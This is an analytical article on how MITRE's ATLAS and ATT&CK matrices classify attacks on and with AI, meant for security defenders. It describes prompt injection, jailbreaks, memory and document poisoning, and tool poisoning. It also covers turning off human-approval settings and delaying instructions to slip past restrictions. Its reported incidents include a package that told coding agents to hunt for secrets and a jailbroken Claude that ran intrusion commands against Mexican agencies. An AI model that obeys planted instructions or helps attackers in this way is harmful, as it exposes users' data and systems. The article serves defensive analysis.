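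Some grades look too low, so a low grade is weak evidence that nobody has used a technique. Deepfake-Assisted Phishing, a sub-technique in which criminals use AI to imitate a trusted person's voice or face, is graded only "feasible", even though MITRE's description of it cites real frauds, including one in which the engineering company Arup reportedly lost $25 million. Extract LLM System Prompt is also graded "feasible", while a separate sub-technique for discovering a model's system prompt is graded "demonstrated", though it's hard to see much difference between the two. Mistakes like these aren't surprising when there are about 180 techniques and sub-techniques to keep up to date.

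### Early warning, or attacks nobody carries out?

Indirect prompt injection is the best argument for accepting research as evidence. National agencies warn about it, and many attacks on agents depend on it. If MITRE had admitted only techniques that it grades as having a recorded incident, ATLAS would still have had no entry for indirect prompt injection in July 2026, almost four years after Willison named prompt injection.

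Waiting for incidents also works less well for AI than for conventional IT. An observed attack can enter a matrix only after the victim notices it, works out what happened and lets somebody publish the details. Since a hijacked agent can leave logs that look normal, some attacks probably go unnoticed. A shortage of reports is therefore weaker evidence of what attackers are doing than it would be for malware.

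A warning is most useful when an agent is being set up, because that is when the company decides which tools and permissions the agent gets. The warning is harder to act on once hundreds of employees depend on the agent's access to their email.

The argument against including attacks shown only in research is that researchers and attackers have different goals. Researchers gain a reputation by finding new attacks, while criminals usually want the cheapest method that works. If phishing still gets results, they have little reason to poison a document collection. A matrix that records research may therefore fill up with attacks that are clever and feasible but that hardly anyone outside research will carry out. Because the matrix gives every attack the same space, a team that tries to cover them all could spend as much time on these as on stolen passwords.

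Commercial interests could make this worse. Zenity, which supplied a large part of the agent material in ATLAS, sells security for agents, so it has good reason to look for new threats to them and little reason to say that one is unimportant. This doesn't make its findings wrong, and MITRE adapted the techniques before including them.

Zenity's two announcements named 25 of its techniques and sub-techniques that went into ATLAS. By July 2026, sixteen months after the first transfer and ten after the second, MITRE graded 2 of them as realized and 23 as demonstrated. Critics could fairly take this as a sign that attackers have little use for them, but some real uses may have gone unrecorded. Several of the 23 are small preparatory steps that a victim would seldom see, such as finding out which tools an agent has. Another, LLM Prompt Obfuscation, includes hiding malicious text by giving it the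 same colour as the page, and it would be surprising if no real attacker had ever done that.

One of the two realized techniques looks more like a successful warning. In Exfiltration via AI Agent Tool Invocation, an attacker gets data out of a company through one of an agent's tools, such as by having it send an email. The technique came from Zenity's research and entered ATLAS in September 2025. MITRE cites a real case in which a tampered email tool for agents stole users' messages. This doesn't prove that the warning came in time, because the data file holds only the current grade of each technique and doesn't show whether the entry or the first real attack came first.

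On balance, MITRE's compromise seems better than either of the stricter rules. The "Demonstrated" grade requires a realistic system, which excludes mere speculation, and Zenity's team attacked a commercial product that companies were already using. Only 5 techniques and 13 sub-techniques in ATLAS rest on academic work alone. With the grades, a cautious team can prepare for attacks that haven't happened yet, while one with less time can start with those that have. This only works if MITRE raises a grade soon after the first real attack, and the deepfake entry suggests it doesn't always do so.

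MITRE could test the value of its early warnings with data it already has, by counting how many of the techniques it graded as demonstrated in September 2025 have since been used by attackers. A high count would strongly support preparing for demonstrated attacks before they happen. If the count stays low even as companies get better at recording what their agents do, defenders would have good reason to give most of those techniques lower priority.

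## How do the tactics and techniques differ between the two kinds of matrix?

Although MITRE took 14 of the 16 ATLAS tactics from ATT&CK, the techniques under those tactics often describe very different attacks. The table below lists the tactics in the matrix's left-to-right order, from the July data file of MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026). The right-hand figures count the techniques labelled only "Enterprise", meaning conventional IT.

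| ATLAS tactic | The attacker's goal | Techniques | Enterprise label only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | Gather information to plan the attack | 8 | 6 |
| Resource Development | Make, buy or steal what the attack needs | 10 | 3 |
| Initial Access | Get into the AI system | 7 | 4 |
| AI Model Access (not in ATT&CK) | Gain some way of using or inspecting a model | 4 | 0 |
| Execution | Run malicious code | 6 | 1 |
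| Persistence | Keep a foothold | 9 | 0 |
| Privilege Escalation | Gain higher permissions | 4 | 2 |
| Defense Evasion | Avoid detection | 15 | 4 |
| Credential Access | Steal account names and passwords | 7 | 4 |
| Discovery | Learn about the AI environment | 9 | 2 |
| Lateral Movement | Move on to other systems | 3 | 2 |
| Collection | Gather data worth stealing or using | 4 | 2 |
| AI Attack Staging (not in ATT&CK) | Tailor the attack to the target model | 6 | 1 |
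| Command and Control | Communicate with compromised systems | 4 | 2 |
| Exfiltration | Get data out | 6 | 1 |
| Impact | Manipulate, disrupt or destroy systems and data | 9 | 0 |

Eight techniques appear in more than one column, so the counts add up to more than the 101 techniques in the matrix.

Attackers who target AI still research their victims and steal passwords in familiar ways, so Reconnaissance and Credential Access consist mostly of conventional techniques. Persistence lists none, but conventional ways of keeping a foothold still work against AI systems. An attacker who breaks into the server that hosts a model could install a start-up script there, and a defender would have to look that method up in ATT&CK. Under Exfiltration, a single entry called Exfiltration via Cyber Means covers every conventional way of getting data out and refers readers to ATT&CK for details.

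MITRE made few changes to the definitions it borrowed from ATT&CK. Initial Access means trying to get into a network in ATT&CK and trying to gain access to the AI system in ATLAS. The ATLAS definition of Credential Access is identical to the ATT&CK wording in *Credential Access (TA0006)*, a page from CISA, the US cybersecurity agency. Of the 101 ATLAS techniques, 28 link to a counterpart in ATT&CK. These links are worth checking before use, because Exploitation for Credential Access and Exploitation for Defense Evasion, for example, both lead to the same ATT&CK technique.

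ATLAS has come to look more like ATT&CK as AI products have gained tools. Among the columns it borrowed from ATT&CK, the file dates Privilege Escalation and Credential Access to October 2023, Command and Control to April 2024, and Lateral Movement to October 2025. An attacker has few permissions to raise and few systems to move to from a model that only classifies images, but many of both from an agent with access to email and files.

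### The two columns that ATT&CK lacks

AI Model Access covers the ways an attacker can reach a model, and it has four techniques:

- AI-Enabled Product or Service means using a product with a model inside it, such as the chatbot on a shop's website.
- AI Model Inference API Access means sending requests to the model through an API, an interface that other programs use.
- Physical Environment Access means changing what the model's sensors pick up, for instance by wearing a T-shirt with a pattern that confuses a camera system.
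- Full AI Model Access means obtaining the model's weights and design, so that the attacker can study it offline.

Most of an attacker's access to a model comes through legitimate use. In conventional IT, using a public service as its owner intended seldom helps an attacker much, but ordinary use of a model lets an attacker see how it responds and feed it data. MITRE also points out that many applications use the same rented models and so share their weaknesses. An attacker can look for a jailbreak on their own account and then try it on another company's chatbot, so that company would see only the finished attack.

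The closest entries in ATT&CK are Active Scanning, in which an attacker probes a system from outside, and Valid Accounts, in which an attacker misuses a real account. Neither describes a customer who signs up, pays and asks questions, so a separate column seems justified. It reminds defenders that they often cannot block this step, because it is the service they offer. They can still record it and limit how fast each customer sends requests.

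AI Attack Staging covers tailoring an attack to a particular model. An attacker might train a proxy model that behaves like the target, then alter an image until the proxy misclassifies it. The same image may then fool the real model. Much of this can happen on the attacker's own computer, which is why MITRE warns that some of these techniques are difficult to mitigate.

The argument for this second column is weaker, because conventional malware writers also prepare offline and can test a file against antivirus products before sending it. ATT&CK covers such preparation under Resource Development. MITRE also sorts the techniques inconsistently. Craft Adversarial Data, the technique in the image example, is in AI Attack Staging and applies only to predictive AI. LLM Prompt Crafting, in which the attacker revises a prompt until it works reliably, is the same kind of work for a language model,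 but MITRE puts it in Resource Development. A team that runs a chatbot therefore has to look in both columns to see how attackers prepare.

AI Attack Staging also contains Generate Malicious Commands, a technique in which an attacker uses a language model to write commands for an attack on ordinary computers. MITRE cites LAMEHUG, malware from the hacking group APT28 that used a model on the public platform Hugging Face. In that case, the model was the attacker's tool, not its target, so the technique doesn't fit MITRE's definition of the column as preparing an attack on a target model.

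### How a shared column changes its meaning

Attackers can pursue the same goal in quite different ways. The table below gives one conventional example and one AI example for each of four shared tactics.

| Tactic | Conventional IT | AI system | What a defender would examine for the AI example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persistence | A script that runs whenever the computer starts | An instruction planted in an agent's memory | The agent's stored memories and when each one appeared |
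| Execution | A command in a shell, such as PowerShell | Text that a model follows as an instruction | The full prompt, including any documents the software added |
| Credential Access | A stolen password file | Access keys in an agent's configuration | Who can read the configuration, and where the keys are in use |
| Exfiltration | A covert network channel to the attacker's server | An email that the agent sends with its own tool | The content and recipient of each tool call |

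Persistence is the tactic that differs most. Reinstalling the operating system would remove an attacker's start-up script, but it may not affect an agent's memory if the provider keeps that on its own servers. An instruction planted in that memory is also an ordinary sentence stored among others, such as a note of the user's preferred date format, so somebody has to read it to see that it doesn't belong.

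Credential Access changes much less, since access keys left in files are an old problem. Agents add to the problem because an agent may need keys for many services, and its configuration gathers them in one place. In RAG Credential Harvesting, the attacker asks an assistant for passwords left in the documents it searches, and so may not have to open a file.

Data can also leave without any tool call. In the technique called LLM Response Rendering, the model's answer contains a link to an image on the attacker's server, with private data inside the link. The user's chat program loads the image automatically, which sends the data to the attacker. A defender who records only tool calls would miss this. Conventional network logs are more useful here because they might show the request to an unfamiliar server.

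### Prompt injection and jailbreaks from the defender's side

MITRE divides LLM Prompt Injection into three sub-techniques, including direct and indirect injection, according to how the attack reaches the model. In a direct injection, the chat log contains both the malicious text and the account that sent it. In an indirect injection, the account in the log is an innocent user's, so an investigator has to find the malicious instructions in what the model read.

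ATLAS added the third form, Triggered, in November 2025. In this form, a user's action or an event in the victim's systems sets off the injection. The event could be the arrival of an email that an agent handles automatically, possibly with nobody watching. This form overlaps with the indirect one, because the instructions may be in the email itself. The separate entry is still useful because a defender can list every event that starts an agent and check which ones an outsider can cause.

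For text that doesn't come directly from the user, MITRE also distinguishes the route it took:

| Source of the malicious text | ATLAS technique |
|---|---|
| The victim's own public-facing application, such as a help desk or mailbox | Prompt Infiltration via Public-Facing Application |
| A website that the attacker controls | Drive-by Compromise |
| A data source that one of the agent's tools consults | AI Agent Tool Data Poisoning |
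| The tool itself | AI Agent Tool Poisoning |

The model may receive the same sentence in each case, but different people can respond to it. The help desk's owner can change what the agent reads from new tickets, for instance, while a malicious tool has to be removed from the agent. MITRE notes that a case can belong to more than one entry, since a help desk may be both a public-facing application and a data source.

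AI Agent Tool Poisoning also includes attacks that don't depend on the model. In July 2026 MITRE gave it three sub-techniques. An attacker may hide instructions in a tool's description, put malicious code in its program, or make it return misleading results. With malicious code, an email tool could send each message correctly and also copy it to the attacker, without any malicious instruction to the model. MITRE grades malicious code, the form closest to conventional malware, as realized, which means an attack has been recorded. It grades hidden instructions as demonstrated and misleading results as only feasible.

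LLM Jailbreak and prompt injection are different techniques, though they often occur together. A prompt injection overrides the application's instructions, while a jailbreak overrides the limits that developers trained into the model. The DAN prompts did both. The hidden line in the CV was prompt injection without a jailbreak, because no developer trains a recruitment model to refuse to recommend a candidate. A model can therefore be very good at refusing dangerous requests and still follow the line in the CV.

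Many jailbreaks use wording alone, such as a request to play a character or write a story. Others build up over several turns, starting with harmless questions and moving gradually towards what the attacker wants. A filter that checks each message separately may miss these attacks, so a defender needs to assess the whole conversation. Attackers who hold a model's weights can also retrain the model or remove its safeguards, and filters on the original developer's servers can't detect what they do with their copy.

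### Poisoned documents, poisoned context and tool calls

MITRE lists RAG Poisoning under Persistence because a planted document stays in the collection and can influence answers long after the attacker leaves. The document may contain a false statement or a set of instructions. An attacker can write the document so that it always comes up in response to one question, and staff who ask about anything else would see no problem.

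A defender's main concern is who can add to the collection. A system whose answers people trust may draw on a folder that any employee can write to, or a mailbox that accepts messages from outside. Cleaning up can also be difficult. In a related technique, False RAG Entry Injection, the attacker makes part of a normal document look like a separate search result with its own title and author. The model may cite this second document, but nobody can find and delete it, because it exists only as text within the first.

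AI Agent Context Poisoning targets the context, which is all the input the model uses when it answers. Its Memory sub-technique covers planted instructions that carry over into later chats, while its Thread sub-technique covers those that last only until the current conversation ends. MITRE gives the example of an agent in a Slack group chat, where one person's malicious message can affect how the agent responds to everyone else.

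Starting a new conversation clears a poisoned thread but not a poisoned memory. Deleting the email that carried the attack may not help in either case, since the agent has already copied the instruction. The defender needs a way to inspect what the agent has stored and remove individual entries.

AI Agent Tool Invocation, in which an attacker gets an agent to use its tools, appears under three tactics. A tool may run code (Execution), reach data that the user cannot open (Privilege Escalation), or connect to another system (Lateral Movement). A single call could do all three, so a defender has to know what each tool does before deciding how serious an unexpected call is.

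A list of approved tools doesn't necessarily cover everything the agent can do. MITRE describes agents that open a special link, which triggers an action in an installed application. Nobody gave the agent that application as a tool, and the link may bypass the usual request for the user's confirmation.

### Does prompt injection belong under Execution?

In ATT&CK, MITRE defines Execution as trying to run malicious code. ATLAS keeps that definition, adding only that the code is in AI artefacts or software, and repeats ATT&CK's example of a PowerShell script. It lists LLM Prompt Injection only under Execution, but prompt injection need not run any malicious code. For example, a prompt injected through a CV can make a recruitment model give a high score while the only programs running are those the model's owner installed.

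One defence of MITRE's choice is that an instruction directs a model as code directs a computer. The comparison is reasonable when an agent acts on the instruction. It is less helpful to an analyst who takes the definition literally, looks for a new process and concludes that nothing executed.

MITRE's industrial version of ATT&CK already has a better definition of Execution, which is running code or manipulating "system functions, parameters, and data in an unauthorized way". The wording is wider because an attacker can damage a power station by changing a setting, without running a program of their own. This definition would also cover the CV, and ATLAS could adopt it without moving any technique to a different column.

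MITRE describes prompt injection as a possible initial access vector, but ATLAS doesn't list the technique under Initial Access. That column includes Drive-by Compromise and Prompt Infiltration via Public-Facing Application, which cover text that an attacker leaves for a model to find, but it omits the simplest case, in which an attacker types into a public chatbot. ATLAS covers that case under AI Model Access followed by Execution. A team that uses the columns as a checklist needs to know this, because a user of a public chatbot doesn't have to break in.

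Persistence transfers more easily to generative AI because the tactic describes the attacker's purpose, not the mechanism. A poisoned memory and a start-up script have little in common technically, but both keep the attacker's influence in place after an interruption.

### ATT&CK has split Defense Evasion and ATLAS has not

In April 2026, MITRE split ATT&CK's Defense Evasion tactic into Stealth and Defense Impairment. It defines Stealth as hiding by blending in with normal activity, without modifying security controls, and Defense Impairment as directly interfering with those controls so that defenders can't see or trust what is happening.

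The July file for ATLAS still has a single Defense Evasion column. It refers to the ATT&CK tactic by its old identifier, TA0005, which MITRE has since given to Stealth. Readers who follow the reference therefore find a definition that excludes disabling a control, although some ATLAS techniques in the column involve doing so.

Sorting the 15 techniques into the new categories could help defenders decide what to check. LLM Prompt Obfuscation, which hides malicious text from people and filters, is clearly stealth. So is Delay Execution of LLM Instructions, in which the attacker tells the model to wait for a later message. Some agents can't use certain tools while untrusted text is part of the current exchange, and the delay lets the instruction take effect after that restriction has ended. Modify AI Agent Configuration is closer to impairment, because an attacker can use it to turn off the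 requirement for human approval. A defender looks for hidden text by examining what the model reads, and for a disabled safeguard by checking its setting.

LLM Jailbreak is harder to assign to a tactic. ATLAS defines Defense Evasion as avoiding detection by AI-enabled security software, but a user who asks a model to play a character without restrictions isn't necessarily hiding anything. Defense Impairment seems the better choice, because the model's refusals are a kind of control and the jailbreak undermines them. The match is still imperfect, since monitoring may continue to work and record the whole conversation.

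The mismatch creates extra work for security teams. Elastic's *Remap detection rules to MITRE ATT&CK v19*, a guide from a security software company, tells customers to move their own detection rules from Defense Evasion to Stealth or Defense Impairment. Anyone who creates or edits a rule in Elastic's software can choose only from the new version of ATT&CK. A team that uses such software for both matrices must decide whether each Defense Evasion technique in ATLAS belongs under Stealth or Defense Impairment, and two teams may well decide differently.

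### What the platform labels can and cannot filter out

Few organisations need all of ATLAS, and its four platform labels help a team set aside techniques that don't apply. Predictive AI covers models that classify or score, such as malware detectors. Generative AI covers models that produce content, and Agentic AI covers those that act through tools. Enterprise covers the conventional IT around them. The labels refer to the system under attack, not the attacker's equipment. Generate Deepfakes, for example, is labelled Predictive AI and Enterprise because a deepfake may target a face-recognition system or an employee.

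| What the team keeps | Techniques left, out of 101 |
|---|---|
| Generative AI | 53 |
| Generative AI and Agentic AI | 65 |
| Generative AI and Enterprise | 86 |
| Generative AI, Agentic AI and Enterprise | 98 |

A team whose chatbot has no tools can use the labels to set aside the 12 techniques that apply only to agents. A company that runs agents on its own network, and keeps every label that describes its systems, can remove only three techniques, all specific to predictive AI.

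Dropping the techniques labelled only Enterprise makes the list much shorter, but it can remove some that matter for generative AI. Drive-by Compromise has only that label, yet its description includes an agent that reads a malicious prompt on a website. Some labels also look like mistakes. Web Session Cookie, a sub-technique for taking over somebody's logged-in session, is labelled only Predictive AI, although MITRE's description mentions chat histories and agents' control panels. A team that filtered out predictive AI would lose it.

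The ATLAS labels don't show who runs the model, which is the most useful distinction for a team that only rents one. ATT&CK is somewhat better in this respect, because its platform labels include SaaS (rented software) and IaaS (rented computing infrastructure) as well as operating systems such as Windows and Linux. ATLAS has no equivalent, so Full AI Model Access has the same three AI labels whether the weights are on the team's own server or in a provider's data centre.

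Such a team has to do the second round of sorting by hand. It can usually treat Full AI Model Access and Manipulate AI Model as questions to ask the provider before signing a contract. The same applies to Training Data Poisoning, unless the team fine-tunes the model (trains it further on its own data). A team that downloads a model and runs it has to consider the template that comes with the model and assembles its prompts. An attacker can tamper with this template to insert hidden instructions without changing the weights, and MITRE added a sub-technique for this in July 2026.

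Renting also makes some techniques more important. In Cost Harvesting, an attacker sends a service many requests, or very demanding ones, to run up its owner's bill. MITRE considers this especially relevant to services that charge by use. The provider's other customers also use the same model as the team, so any of them can practise an attack on it.

### Did MITRE borrow too much from ATT&CK?

Ee, O'Brien and colleagues (2023) criticised ATLAS's tactics before it contained much about language models. Their paper, *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks*, looked at how developers of the most capable models could use methods from cyber security. They called ATLAS a solid starting point but found that it was aimed at security experts and had little detail on risks specific to frontier AI. They wrote that its tactics were closely adapted from those for conventional IT.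 They recommended restructuring the tactics around AI, with one such as compromising training pipelines, and adding more techniques for bypassing a model's safeguards.

MITRE soon did part of what Ee and colleagues suggested, adding LLM Jailbreak to ATLAS 12 days after their report was published on 13 October 2023. But it did the opposite with tactics. The four it has added since then all come from ATT&CK, and none is specific to AI.

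The criticism still applies to companies that train models. Suppose a developer wants to know how somebody could tamper with its training. The relevant techniques are spread over at least five columns:

- Publish Poisoned AI Artifacts is under Resource Development.
- AI Supply Chain Compromise is under Initial Access.
- Training Data Poisoning is under Persistence.
- Manipulate AI Model is under both Persistence and AI Attack Staging.
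- Erode Dataset Integrity is under Impact.

Training Data Poisoning also fits oddly under Persistence. The tactic's name suggests an intruder who already has a foothold and wants to keep it, but an attacker can poison training data without one, by changing a public web page and waiting for a developer to collect it. The developer's security team could misread the whole column as advice on what to do after a break-in.

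But a tactic is a goal, and the proposed tactic, compromising a training pipeline, is usually a means to one. The attacker may want to plant a hidden behaviour, ruin the model or steal the data, and these call for different responses. A new set of columns would also make ATLAS harder to use alongside ATT&CK, which matters when an attack crosses from an agent to a server. The borrowed columns are a reasonable choice for companies that deploy agents, because agents have accounts, permissions and connections to other systems, much like the computers MITRE designed the columns for.

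Ee and colleagues also wanted a separate catalogue for attacks that use AI against other targets, possibly with limited public access so that it wouldn't help attackers. MITRE has instead put some of these techniques, including Generate Malicious Commands, into ATLAS. This makes the matrix harder to use for a team protecting a model, because a listed technique may be an attack on their model or an attack that uses someone else's.

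MITRE could address much of the criticism without changing the columns. It already labels each mitigation in ATLAS with the phases of a system's life it applies to, such as model evaluation or deployment. If it labeled techniques the same way, a developer could find all those that can be used during training, whichever column they are in. Similar labels could show whether a technique targets a model or uses one, and whether the model's provider or its customer can act against it.

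## How far does the conventional matrix now cover AI?

By October 2026, ATT&CK had entries for attacks on AI systems and for attackers' use of AI against other targets. Its coverage of attackers' use of AI is much better. Someone who gets a model to write malware or search a network mostly uses methods that ATT&CK has listed for years, whereas most of the AI-specific techniques in ATLAS have no ATT&CK equivalent.

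### Attacks on AI and attacks with AI

An attack on AI targets a model or the software around it, as in the case of the CV with a hidden instruction. An attack with AI uses a model as a tool, and the victim may not use AI at all.

The distinction determines who can act. A company can decide what its own assistant reads and which tools the assistant has. It doesn't control the model a criminal uses to write phishing emails, so it has to defend against the emails. The model's provider can refuse requests and ban accounts, but only on its own service. The security company Kaspersky expects such controls to have little effect, because attackers can remove the safeguards from open models and often run them on consumer hardware, according to IT-Online's *How AI is driving cybersecurity trends in 2027* (2026).

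Some attacks are of both kinds, because the attackers use AI as a tool but the AI belongs to the victims. In August 2025, attackers published tampered versions of Nx, a software package for developers. According to ITmedia's *「エラーログをAIに解析させる」だけで感染 社内のAIを乗っ取る攻撃、対策は？*, a script ran after installation and checked whether the computer had a coding agent such as Claude Code or Gemini CLI. It then told the agent to look for cryptocurrency wallets and access keys, with the usual requests for approval switched off. Thousands of secrets leaked from hundreds of organisations, although the agents sometimes refused. The victims could have restricted what their agents were able to do.

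Attackers can also use just the name of an AI product, with AI as neither the target nor the tool. By May 2026, Kaspersky had counted more than 92,000 attacks in which malware or unwanted software posed as a popular AI product. A total for "AI-related attacks" therefore means little without an explanation of what it includes.

### The AI entries in versions 19 and 20

MITRE added entries for attackers' use of AI in version 19, in April 2026, and for prompt injection in version 20, in October.

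| Entry | Tactic | Version | What the attacker does | Kind of attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Query Public AI Services (T1682) | Reconnaissance | 19 | Asks a public model to collect and analyse information about a target | With AI |
| Generate Content (T1683) | Resource Development | 19 | Makes text, sound, images or video to deceive people, with or without AI | Sometimes with AI |
| Indirect Prompt Injection (T1698) | Execution | 20 | Hides instructions in content that a model reads | On AI |
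| Direct Prompt Injection (T1699) | Execution | 20 | Types instructions into the model | On AI |

The Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *Enterprise ATT&CK Changelog* gives MITRE's definitions of the two earlier entries. Query Public AI Services includes asking a model which people to target, which business relationships would make a false story believable, or what damaging information could support blackmail. The victim can't see these queries because they pass between the attacker and the AI provider.

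Generate Content has one sub-technique for written material and another for audio-visual material. It covers phishing emails whether a person or a chatbot writes them, so counting its uses wouldn't measure the use of AI. Generate Content excludes malicious code, which belongs under Develop Capabilities, and an older entry called Artificial Intelligence covers obtaining the AI tools. An attacker's work with one chatbot could therefore fall under four entries. This division is reasonable because a company should check a strange voice message from its chief executive in the same way whether a person or a model produced the voice.

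Prompt injection first appeared in version 19 in an entry on hiding text with invisible Unicode characters, where MITRE mentions that some attackers conceal prompt injections this way. MITRE made prompt injection a separate technique in version 20. Rees, in *Interactive MITRE ATT&CK Matrix*, marks both forms as new and shows them in the same column as Command and Scripting Interpreter, the technique that includes PowerShell. Defenders no longer have to classify the CV attack under Exploit Public-Facing Application.

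MITRE's ATLAS matrix has one prompt injection technique with three sub-techniques, while its ATT&CK matrix has two separate techniques and none for the triggered form. An analyst who moves a case of triggered injection from ATLAS to ATT&CK therefore has to decide where it belongs. ATT&CK version 20 also covers data theft through AI agents, according to the Japanese news report *MITRE ATT&CK v20公開、AI悪用・MFA回避の攻撃手法を追加* (三村, 2026).

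MITRE requires stricter evidence for ATT&CK than for ATLAS, yet it added Indirect Prompt Injection to ATT&CK only three months after grading the same attack in ATLAS as demonstrated but not realized. By then, there was public evidence of real attempts. ITmedia reports that Palo Alto Networks' research team, Unit 42, found hidden instructions to AI systems on many public websites in 2026. Some were meant to get an advertisement approved or to push phishing pages up the search results. Google examined a large archive of web pages and found that the share of malicious injections rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. There were still few confirmed compromises.

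Researchers have also shown that the attack works inside real companies. In a test called AgentJacking, they sent fake error messages to Sentry, a service that developers use to monitor faults. Each message included an instruction for any AI agent reading it to install a package. Agents at more than 100 companies did so and contacted the researchers' server. Taken together, the evidence justifies an entry in ATT&CK because it shows that attackers are trying the technique, but not how often they succeed.

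A new entry in the matrix doesn't always come with a new defence. MITRE added no enterprise mitigations in version 20 and only made minor corrections to the existing ones, so any mitigation for prompt injection has to come from the general measures already listed, such as limits on an account's permissions.

Detection has changed slightly more. Between the two releases, the number of detection strategies rose from 697 to 703, but MITRE added no new data components, its term for the kinds of record that analytics use. A team that wants to detect prompt injection will probably have to treat prompts as Application Log Content, a broad existing category, and make sure its software logs them. D3FEND, MITRE's separate catalogue of defensive methods, is also incomplete. Its page on *Indirect*, the ATLAS entry for indirect prompt injection, links the attack to no digital artefacts and includes a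 request for contributions.

### Which ATLAS techniques have no counterpart in ATT&CK?

In July 2026, 73 of the 101 ATLAS techniques had no link to an ATT&CK counterpart. Version 20 of ATT&CK can't have changed that number much, because it added only nine techniques and sub-techniques by Rees's count, and some of those have nothing to do with AI. About 70 ATLAS techniques probably still have no direct counterpart.

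The figure is approximate because MITRE links techniques to ATT&CK inconsistently. In the July data file of *Adversarial Threat Landscape for AI Systems* (2026), the technique for searching technical publications links to ATT&CK, as do its sub-techniques for preprints and blogs, but its sub-technique for journals does not. Some other missing links may also be oversights.

The larger gaps are clear from the names in version 20:

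- **Persistence** has 22 techniques in ATT&CK, but none for RAG Poisoning, Training Data Poisoning or AI Agent Context Poisoning.
- **Execution** has no entry for AI Agent Tool Invocation, although it now has the prompt injection that often leads to it.
- **Stealth and Defense Impairment** have no entry for LLM Jailbreak.
- **AI Model Access and AI Attack Staging** still don't exist as tactics in ATT&CK. It has no technique for training a proxy model, for example.

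A team that uses only ATT&CK can now record that a malicious email redirected its agent. If the email also planted an instruction in the agent's memory, ATT&CK has no entry for that step, so the team may not check the memory and the attack may resume the next day.

### The breach of Mexican government agencies

Version 20 of ATT&CK lists a prominent attack that used AI as a "campaign", its term for a record of one operation and the techniques used in it. Gambit Security, a security company, reported that a single attacker had used Claude to break into Mexican government agencies, starting in December 2025. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Hacker used Anthropic's Claude AI to steal Mexican government data* (2026), the attacker took 150 gigabytes of data, including documents related to 195 million taxpayer records.

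The attacker told Claude in Spanish to act as an elite hacker. Claude warned about malicious intent at first, but later complied and ran thousands of commands on government networks. Express Computer's *AI attacks are no longer experimental*, which summarises research by the security company Check Point, reports that the attacker made the jailbreak last by putting instructions in a file that the AI tool read each time it started. A second AI system processed the stolen data and sent instructions back to the first.

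ITmedia's *Claudeが“司令塔”となってメキシコ公共機関をサイバー攻撃 1万7000行のツールで攻撃の全プロセスを自動化* reports that Claude wrote about 17,000 lines of code in 49 modules, which collected credentials, raised privileges and moved between computers. Dragos, an industrial security company, analysed the tools and found that they combined known techniques. It was more worried by how quickly Claude revised the code when something failed. At a water utility, Claude identified the server that led to the industrial equipment and used the product's documentation to list likely passwords, but Dragos found no evidence that it got in.

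Several agencies dispute the account. Mexico's tax authority said it had checked its access logs and found no evidence of a breach, and the electoral institute said it had not identified one either. Researchers learned of the operation from material on the attacker's own servers. Anthropic confirmed that someone had jailbroken Claude, and it banned the accounts. The misuse of Claude is therefore better established than the amount of data stolen.

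ATT&CK has long listed the steps taken inside the government networks, but not the jailbreak, which ATLAS covers. The agencies could not have done anything about the jailbreak, because protecting Claude was Anthropic's responsibility. Their defences had to deal with stolen credentials and movement between computers, as they would against a human intruder.

### What Anthropic found in 832 banned accounts

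Anthropic has applied ATT&CK to a much larger set of cases. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) studies 832 accounts that the company banned from Claude for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Automated safeguards and investigators identified the accounts. The 832 are only a subset of the accounts Anthropic banned, chosen because they had enough detail to map.

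For each account, the team wrote a summary of the activity, extracted the attacker's methods and matched them to version 18 of ATT&CK. This gave 13,873 recorded actions across all 14 tactics in that version. They covered 482 distinct entries, which Guru and colleagues call sub-techniques in one place and techniques in another. The count seems to include both. About 99% of the actions matched the enterprise matrix and the rest matched the mobile one.

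Most of the attackers wanted help with preparation. They used Claude to develop malware in 560 accounts (67%) and to disguise files or code in 64.7% of accounts. They used it for lateral movement between computers in only 54 accounts (6.5%).

The team then gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100, made up of three parts.

| Part of the score | Points | What raises it |
|---|---|---|
| Threat | 0–35 | Clear malicious intent, technical skill, links to known threats, efforts to avoid detection |
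| Vulnerability | 0–35 | The model's ability to help with the harm, and access through an API or coding agent |
| Impact | 0–30 | Actual or potential consequences of the AI's help |

Claude graded technical skill from the account's prompts and use of tools. The team added the parts because multiplying them would give zero whenever one was missing, as when someone has built working malware but not yet used it on anybody. Guru and colleagues accept that the score therefore measures how concerning a case is and doesn't predict whether an attack will succeed.

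The share of accounts rated medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. The median number of techniques was 16 in both halves, but attackers wanted different kinds of help. Requests to develop malware and other tools fell by 12%, for example, while requests to find accounts on a system, which usually come from attackers already inside it, rose by 8.9%.

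The number of techniques an attacker used was a poor guide to skill. The least capable attackers used about 16 on average and the most capable about 20, according to TechRadar's *The most dangerous attacker of the past year looked completely ordinary*. The number of techniques was also a poor guide to risk. Its correlation with the risk score was 0.27, so it accounted for only about 7% of the variation in scores.

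### Does ATT&CK miss how an agent chains its steps?

Guru and colleagues base their main criticism of ATT&CK on a state-sponsored espionage campaign that Anthropic disrupted in November 2025. The campaign was the most dangerous operation in the study and received the maximum score of 100, but it used 30 techniques across 13 tactics. Dozens of medium-risk accounts used similar numbers, and some low-risk accounts used more.

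The attackers connected Claude Code to ordinary tools for testing network security and let it run them. Claude scanned the targets' public services and exploited a flaw in a web server that let it pass commands into an internal cloud network. It found access keys there and used them to reach further systems. It chose many of these steps itself and adapted when it encountered unexpected software. Claude then compressed tens of thousands of records for removal, but a person directed the final download.

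Each step has a name in ATT&CK, but no entry covers an agent choosing the next step and carrying it out without waiting for a person. Guru and colleagues want MITRE to add categories for this kind of behaviour that span the matrix, and say that Anthropic is discussing this with MITRE. Their study used version 18, but the criticism still applies because the known AI entries in versions 19 and 20 also describe single steps.

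The score of 100 adds little to the argument, because Anthropic's method gives points for how much the model helped and how serious the consequences were. An operation in which Claude did most of the work against government targets would score highly whatever techniques it used. The account of what Claude did is better evidence that counting techniques leaves something out.

ATT&CK omits the order of steps by design, which does little harm for prevention. A stolen key works equally well for a person and an agent, and a web server with no route into the internal network would have obstructed both. The order does matter for detection. TechRadar's article, by a security director at the data company Cribl, points out that routine actions such as looking up accounts are more suspicious when they happen in quick succession and end with somebody gathering data. ATT&CK's analytics can describe such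 sequences, as the one for phishing attachments does, but each analytic belongs to a single technique.

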